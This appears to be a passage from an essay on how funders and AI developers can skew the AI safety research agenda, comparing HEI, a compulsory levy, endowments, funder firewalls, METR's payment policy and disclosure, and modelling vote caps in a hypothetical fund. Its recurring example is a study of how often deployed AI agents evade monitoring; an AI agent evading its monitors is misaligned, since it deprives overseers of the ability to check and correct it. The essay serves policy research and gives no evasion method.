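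Job prospects may influence researchers' choice of topic as much as grants do. One group of mentors in the summer 2026 programme offered projects on subjects such as security, the inner workings of models and AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it works against its operators. According to MATS, people in this group often go on to long-term jobs at organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. Someone who hopes for one of those jobs has a reason to pick a topic that these employers hire for, whoever pays for the fellowship. Some of these topics could embarrass developers, so the incentive doesn't always discourage such work.

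### Donors with interests and beliefs

Philanthropies can skew an agenda too, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, has far more money than the others. Suppose researchers wanted $15 million to study how often AI agents evade monitoring. That would be at most 1.5% of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026, but at least 15% of Macroscopic's budget and more than a third of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in a typical year. If Coefficient turned the project down, few other donors could easily fund it.

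Coefficient Giving also proposes topics itself. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious projects on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A donor who looks for neglected problems can correct a skew that companies have caused. But the donor's staff decide which problems count as critical, and founders will pay attention to their list.

Some donors also have money in AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Chen gives no figures, but the suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first big funding round and Moskovitz had taken part. The announcement doesn't show what either owns today.

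Chen mainly worries that a crash in AI companies' value would shrink the budget for safety research. A commenter replied that the money might matter less in that case, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. A donor's shares could also affect the choice of topics. A developer has reason to fear a study of its own product, which could hurt sales. An investor with shares in several developers might not mind that study, since the other developers could gain, but would lose money if research led governments to restrict the whole industry.

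Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing grants from donors who hold AI shares with grants from donors who don't. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, could supply the list of grants. Finding out what each donor owns would be harder, because private investors rarely have to disclose their holdings. The comparison would also have to account for differences in belief, since people who invested early in AI companies may have had unusual views about AI before they invested.

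A donor's beliefs can skew a research agenda even when the donor has no financial interest in it. A donor who thinks AI could kill everyone has an honest reason to pass over research on biased hiring software. Strauss and colleagues argue that this outlook spread from AI companies to university centres. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees complained that at one conference "the safety groups have money and presence". A sincere belief is not a conflict of interest by Bero and Grundy's rules of thumb, but a field with one dominant donor can still end up with large gaps if the donor's beliefs are wrong.

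### Influence without a vote

Developers can also influence outside research by deciding what researchers may see, which leaves no vote to examine afterwards. Suppose the imaginary fund took away the developers' votes, and the smaller members chose to study how often agents evade monitoring. The researchers would need records of what deployed agents did and what the monitors missed, which only the developers and their customers have. If they refused to share them, the researchers would have to set up artificial tests, which might show whether agents can evade a monitor but not how often they do so in real use.

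Outside researchers already work with limited data. Strauss and colleagues list what companies keep to themselves, including records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and internal test results. Outsiders mostly study incidents reported in the press and a few collections of chat logs. Companies that partner with universities typically limit access and require researchers to get their approval before publishing. Companies' own published studies can also leave out important users. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study conversations while protecting privacy, but as of early 2025 it covered people who used Anthropic's app and not businesses that built products on its models.

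Companies have good reasons to refuse access to their logs, which contain private conversations and trade secrets. Someone could also use the logs to sue. Strauss and colleagues call the secrecy "an economically rational response" to lawsuits and competition. But companies have the most reason to withhold the logs that researchers most need, those that show a product harming people.

Companies can also withdraw access after a field has come to rely on it. Most social media companies gave researchers extensive data in the mid-2010s and later restricted it, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Researchers whose upcoming papers depend on a company's data have a reason to avoid annoying that company, even if it gives them no money.

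Free computing can influence research topics more gently. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, Tinker, to people doing safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as improving a model's defensive skills without making it better at attacks, and invites other ideas. The company had recently released open-weight models itself, so it would benefit from ways to make them safer, as would the public. But the credits would be of little use to someone who wanted to interview people about their relationships with chatbots.

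Researchers can download and study open-weight models without asking the developer, which gives them some independence. But they still can't see the filters, instructions and monitoring software that a company adds to a finished product, so studying the model alone can't show how well those safeguards work.

Taking away companies' votes would make little difference to research that depends on their records, because they control access to those records. Votes matter more for research that needs only money. A university could run the $300,000 study of how people interact with AI without any developer's permission, so a developer that wanted to prevent it could do so only through the study's funders.

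## Which rules keep funders from controlling the agenda?

A research body can take away its funders' votes and still depend on their money. Rules to protect its agenda therefore have to limit the influence companies gain through funding without driving away too much of that funding. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies how air pollution harms people, has tried to do this since 1980. Its core funding comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and from vehicle manufacturers.

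### The Health Effects Institute

HEI grew out of a 1977 requirement by Congress that vehicle makers test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, recalled in the talk *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that the companies and the EPA got on badly and produced "dueling, defensive science". Their leaders eventually agreed to jointly fund research that both sides could trust.

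The head of the EPA and the main industry funders must both approve the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the funders. The research committee chooses and oversees the studies. The review committee, which has no part in the studies, examines the results and publishes a commentary on each study. HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar funders' employees from sitting on either committee or taking part in decisions about which studies to fund.

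Because the regulator and the industry must both approve the board, each can block people it considers hostile. That probably keeps out strong partisans of either side, but it could also keep out someone who wanted to study a failure that embarrassed both.

HEI has published findings that can't have pleased all its funders. In the late 1990s, industry groups and lawmakers questioned two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death, because the EPA had based new pollution limits on the studies. HEI reanalysed the data and confirmed the original findings in 2000, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). In 2010, its review of research on traffic pollution found strong evidence that it worsens children's asthma.

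A study that HEI published in 2025 was even less convenient for vehicle makers, especially any that wanted governments to fix roads instead of regulating exhausts. It found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic jams had done little. Other findings have been more welcome to industry. For example, ozone had few effects on the heart and blood vessels in an experiment with nearly 90 older adults.

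These findings are good evidence that funders don't control HEI's results, but weaker evidence that they don't control its choice of questions. Funders help shape HEI's five-year research plan and can comment on draft calls for proposals. According to the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), HEI also consults scientists and environmental groups on the plan. But HigherGov, a database of government spending, lists the EPA's latest award as funding for research needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors". A vehicle maker can therefore argue against a topic before the research committee sees any proposals on it.

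The main criticism of this kind of partnership is that it addresses individuals' conflicts of interest but not the institution's. Redman (2023), in *Rebalancing commercial and public interests in prioritizing biomedical, social and environmental aspects*, calls the wider problem a structural conflict of interest, in which the interests of one sector unduly influence the institutions of another. Redman writes about medicine, but the criticism also applies to HEI, because even if no scientist on its committees had ties to vehicle makers, they could all still be working from a plan that vehicle makers helped to shape.

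In HEI's defence, its plan for 2020 to 2025 included particles from tyres and brakes, a subject that could lead to new rules for its funders' products. A better test would be to compare the topics that funders suggested or opposed with those in the final plans, but nobody seems to have done this.

HEI's approach also limits its relevance. HEI takes no policy positions because its board fears that people would see later studies as attempts to defend those positions. An AI safety body with the same rule could report how often agents evade monitoring but couldn't recommend that governments require better monitors.

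### Who stopped paying?

The recent threat to HEI's funding has come from the government. The EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* lists a $25 million grant that ended in March 2025. The next grant, which began that September, is worth $15 million over five years. The EPA had also awarded $25 million over five years in 2011, according to Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011). Its support has therefore fallen from $5 million a year to $3 million, before adjusting for inflation.

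According to HEI's accounts, its income from the EPA's grants for its main programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, partly because of the gap between grants. EPA contracts for energy research, which mostly concerns oil and gas production, rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. The agency's total payments therefore went up, but it now pays for more work on a subject it has specified and less of the programme it shares with vehicle makers. HEI spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year.

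Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If they continue at that level and all go to the main programme, industry will soon be paying for nearly two-thirds of a programme that it and the government were meant to fund equally. The government also has its own interests. HigherGov lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the new grant's goals, along with clean air. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is still operating, and in November 2026 it was inviting early-career researchers to apply for three years of funding, according to its *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports*.

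Companies have kept paying HEI for decades without choosing its projects. That weakens the argument that companies will pay for safety research only if they get a vote, but AI developers may not behave the same way. Vehicle makers had a legal duty to produce the science somehow, and HEI costs them little because about 20 companies split the industry's share, which comes to less than $300,000 each.

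The National Academies' *Considering Models, Processes, and Principles to Protect Research Independence and Quality* (2023) records that Lisa Bero worked at two institutions that tried to pool company money for research, and that companies withdrew from both, presumably because they would get neither recognition nor influence.

### A compulsory levy

A law can prevent companies from withdrawing their funding when they dislike a rule. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes accounting rules for US companies, once relied partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and from companies that had to follow its rules. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 replaced these contributions with a compulsory fee on publicly traded companies. Companies with a higher market value pay more, but the fee doesn't give them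 any votes.

The board's decisions on stock options allow a rough comparison of its behavior before and after the fee. In 1994 it dropped a plan to make companies count employee stock options as an expense, after strong opposition from companies and Congress. It adopted the requirement in 2004, two years after the law introduced the fee. The fee doesn't fully explain the change, because the scandals had also made it harder for companies to argue for lenient accounting.

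Companies can still lobby politicians to put pressure on the board. In 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress told the board's chairman at a hearing to relax the rules on valuing banks' assets or face legislation, and the board relaxed them within weeks.

A fee of 0.1% of revenue to fund AI safety research would raise $20 million a year from a developer with revenue of $20 billion. It would also charge competitors that would otherwise benefit from the research for free. But a legislature would have to pass it over the companies' likely objections, and a later government could cut the fee or spend the money on something else. The law would also have to settle who chooses the topics. If it let developers elect the fund's board, they could still control the agenda through the board, even though they could no longer threaten to withdraw their money.

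### An endowment

An organization with an endowment receives a large sum once and lives on the investment returns, so it doesn't have to ask its founders for more. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes this for a new institute on AI governance, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. The endowment would be irrevocable, so donors could never take it back. To cover its budget by spending 4% of the endowment each year, the institute would need $300 million.

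Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that industry-funded bodies tend to seek consensus because they depend on the goodwill of the companies they study. One example is the Partnership on AI, a group founded and largely funded by technology companies. Wallsten credits it with useful work, such as a database of AI incidents, but calls it "a very well-funded conversation".

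Money alone doesn't keep an institute independent or even open. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, though Wallsten says neither its funding nor the quality of its work was the problem. The proposed institute would therefore belong to no university or government. The Santa Fe Institute, an independent centre for research on complex systems that has lasted since 1984, offers some precedent. Companies pay it for access to ideas, under rules that stop them from directing the research.

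An endowment removes a donor's influence only after the gift. Wallsten warns that founders' preferences can persist for a long time through the choice of the first board, the way later members are appointed and the wording of the mission. If donors gave shares in AI companies, the institute would have a financial interest in those companies until it sold the shares.

Independence from donors can also shield an institute from criticism. If its scholars spend ten years on questions that interest only them, no funder can withdraw its money in protest. Wallsten would have outsiders review the work, and would redesign or abandon the institute if it hadn't informed a single decision by a government or company within five years. That is a sensible check, but reviewers would have to avoid rewarding easy questions that produce quick results. Wallsten cites as a warning Meta's Oversight Board, which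 has an irrevocable trust of $280 million but mostly reviews individual decisions about online posts because that work is concrete and achievable.

The design also limits what the institute could study. Wallsten wants it to avoid questions that require access to companies' models, so that it never depends on their goodwill. It could study whether competition leads developers to cut back on monitoring, but it would leave some of the most threatening questions to others, such as how often developers' agents evade the monitors they have.

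### A funder firewall

Few AI safety funders are likely to provide 25 years of funding at once. A body that needs new contributions every year can instead promise that its funders will have no say in its work. In May 2026 Common Sense Media, a US charity best known for reviewing films and apps for parents, started the Youth AI Safety Institute on these terms. The institute sets safety standards for AI products that children use, tests the products and publishes the results. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropists.

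Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the institute would have complete editorial independence and sole responsibility for its standards, research and evaluations. Its advisers cannot be current employees or affiliates of its funders. Former employees of AI companies can serve, and one adviser used to run AI strategy at Apple. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests.

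Gruber (2026), a technology writer, wished the institute luck but was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, raised the same concern with Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's AI work. Hendrix pointed out that companies also take part in the work of government safety institutes, but that those institutes rely less on company money.

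Reed replied that companies had no say in the tests, the results or what the institute published, and that Common Sense Media had spent 20 years annoying companies whose products it rated. Reed also argued that the US government was unwilling to do this testing itself. Common Sense Media's ratings of ChatGPT as "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude as "moderate risk" give some support to the claim of independence. But those ratings predate the institute, so they can't show how it will behave with a budget of $20 million a year that companies partly fund.

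Reed invited people to judge the institute by its rigour. They can check a published rating by repeating the test or comparing the scores of funders and non-funders, but they can't check a test that the institute never ran. Suppose its staff were choosing between a study of whether chatbots give teenagers dangerous advice and one of whether teenagers who use chatbots for hours a day do worse at school. A company can fix bad advice, but it makes money from heavy use. Staff who worried about next year's budget might choose the first study even if no funder had said anything to them.

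The institute also wants companies to adopt its standards publicly, and Reed deals directly with senior people at those companies. Both make sense, because the standards can protect children only if companies follow them. But they also give the staff a reason to prefer standards that companies will accept, even if the firewall works as promised.

The institute's public list of funders has no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether losing Anthropic's money would mean cancelling a conference or half the tests. With little effort, the institute could make its promise easier to check by publishing how much each company gives and for how long, and by reporting any attempt by a funder to influence its choice of tests.

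### Refusing payment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has a simpler policy. It funds its evaluations with donations and doesn't accept payment for them from AI companies, so a developer can't reward METR for a favorable report with another contract or punish it for a critical one by hiring a competitor.

METR has accepted free access to models and free computing from developers. Once a model is on sale, anyone can pay to test it, so the developer's permission matters less. But the developer decides whether METR gets any access to a model before release, or to one kept for internal use. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this condition did not apply to the other reports on its website.

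If an evaluator refuses payment from developers, they can't influence it through fees, but they can still influence it by controlling access to their models. The evaluator also comes to depend on donors, who may have their own views about which dangers matter and whose funding limits how much testing it can do. If a thorough evaluation cost $1 million and donors gave $10 million a year, METR could do ten evaluations a year, however many models developers released. A compulsory levy could pay for more evaluations without letting developers choose who did them.

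### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is the most common remedy and the easiest to adopt. Committee members declare their interests, and others decide how much to trust them. But experiments have found that disclosure can make advice worse.

In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret. Disclosure made the guessers trust them less, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. One explanation is that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

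Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest at Cornell University, summarised research on disclosure at a workshop recorded by the National Academies. When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people often ignore the disclosure or discount the advice inconsistently, because they don't know how much bias to correct for. If they are busy or distracted, they may take the disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the adviser more. Others trust the adviser less but follow the advice anyway, because refusing would look like an accusation.

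How disclosure affects advisers depends on what they think their job is. Sah found that disclosing a conflict of interest increased bias in a financial setting, where people expected advisers to look after themselves, and reduced it in a medical setting, where the norm was to put patients first. In the medical setting, disclosure reminded advisers of that norm, and simply reminding them that they had a conflict had the same effect. A safety fund could therefore open each meeting by stating whom the research is meant to protect. This would cost nothing, but it may be less effective for company representatives who feel that their first duty is to their employer.

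Sah and Loewenstein also found that people who know they will have to disclose conflicts sometimes avoid them so they can declare none. This may be the best argument for disclosure. A professor who hopes to join a fund's committee might turn down a consulting job with a developer. But the developer can't avoid having an interest in its own products, so disclosure doesn't have this effect on it.

Disclosure has another weakness when funders set a research agenda, because it can't alert readers to a study that a company voted down. In the National Academies' *Do Sponsoring Organizations Influence Research?* (2023), Bero argues that disclosure cannot remove bias but makes it easier to study. For example, researchers could compare the votes of members with and without conflicts of interest, but only if the fund also published those votes.

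### Redesigning a fund

Several of these rules could work together in the seven-member fund from the discussion of voting power. Members get one vote for each $1 million they contribute, so the three large members have 4 votes each and the four small members have 1 each. The total pays for four projects a year, and a topic needs a simple majority. The large members are AI developers, and they all oppose a study of how often agents already on sale evade monitoring.

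Suppose a cap limits each member to two votes, however much it pays. The large payers then have 6 of the 10 votes, which is still a majority when they vote together, as they would against the monitoring study.

The large payers might also stop paying for votes they couldn't use, as with the National Science Foundation's cap. The budget would then fall from $16 million to $10 million, enough for only two projects at $4 million each. A cap of one vote each would leave the large payers with 3 of 7 votes, but they would have even less reason to pay more than $1 million.

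The fund could keep the cap of two and add five independent members with one vote each. An outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, would have to appoint them, and they could have no financial ties to AI companies. HEI's funders approve its board, which gives them more influence than funders would have under this rule.

| Rules | Large payers' votes | Votes needed to pass a topic | Large payers' share of Banzhaf power | If the large payers vote together |
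|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 12 of 16 | 9 | 89% | They win alone |
| Cap of two votes | 6 of 10 | 6 | 62% | They win alone |
| Cap of two and five independents | 6 of 15 | 8 | 41% | They need two more votes to pass a topic |

The large payers can no longer pass a topic alone, but they can still easily block one. If they oppose the monitoring study, it needs 8 of the 9 votes held by the four small payers and five independents, so it fails if any two of those nine also vote against it. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of supporting the study, independently of the others, it would pass only about 44% of the time.

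Paying five independent members $50,000 a year each would cost $250,000, less than 2% of the original budget. The bigger drawback may be that people with no ties to AI companies know less about how the products fail. The developers could still tell them about problems, but the independent members would have to judge whether a topic was impractical or only unwelcome to the developers. Independent members might also hope to work for a developer later, so the fund could bar them from doing so for a year or two after they leave.

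The fund could reserve $4 million a year, enough for one project, for the independents to spend on topics that no payer had proposed. The payers could not then vote down the monitoring study. They would still vote on the rest of the money, so the fund would keep most of the benefit of their knowledge.

If the reserve covers only topics that no payer has proposed, a developer can disqualify the monitoring study by proposing it and then voting against it. The independents should therefore also be able to fund topics that payers proposed and the members rejected.

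The reserve should also be a fixed sum. If it were a quarter of the budget and the large payers cut their contributions to $2 million each, the reserve would shrink to $2.5 million, and the independents would have to save for two years to afford the study. With a fixed reserve of $4 million, the study could start immediately, and the remaining $6 million would pay for one ordinary project with some left over. The fund would then do two projects a year instead of four, but one would be a study that the developers could otherwise have blocked.

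Even with a fixed reserve, total funding for research that threatens developers may rise by less than $4 million. If the small payers expect the independents to fund research on monitoring, they may use their own votes for something else.

**Multi-year commitments** weaken a developer's threat to leave over a study it can't vote down. Under five-year contracts, a developer that objected to the monitoring study in the second year would have to keep paying until the end of the fifth, when the study might already be public. The contracts should end in different years, so that the fund never risks losing all three large payers at once. They should also be enforceable, because the National Football League's pledge for brain research ended with more than half the money unspent. Payers could put their contributions into a trust in advance, though a large payer would then have to deposit $20 million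 for five years.

Funders could again threaten to leave as each contract neared its end, so staff might postpone awkward topics until after the renewal. Companies might also commit less money if they couldn't withdraw it later. A small developer may not know whether it will exist in five years. The contracts should fix the payments and leave the topics open, because an agenda set five years ago would miss many of the dangers of today's AI systems.

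The fund could publish every proposed topic, how each member voted and a short reason for each rejection. If the developers rejected the monitoring study, a charity or government could then learn of the gap and pay for the study. Researchers could also check whether the developers' commercial interests explained their objections better than cost or difficulty did.

Publishing the list would cost little, but it could make members less candid. A developer might not propose research on a flaw in its own product if publication would reveal the flaw to customers and attackers. The fund could delay publication for six months and leave out technical details that would help attackers, as long as the independent members decided what to leave out. Some topics would still never reach the list, because researchers who expected a rejection wouldn't bother to propose them. Letting anyone suggest topics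 anonymously would help.

Even with all five changes, the fund might not be able to do the monitoring study properly, because the developers would still control the records of what their agents do. The fund could require members to share those records, with protection for customers' privacy, but the developers with the most embarrassing records would have the strongest reason not to join.
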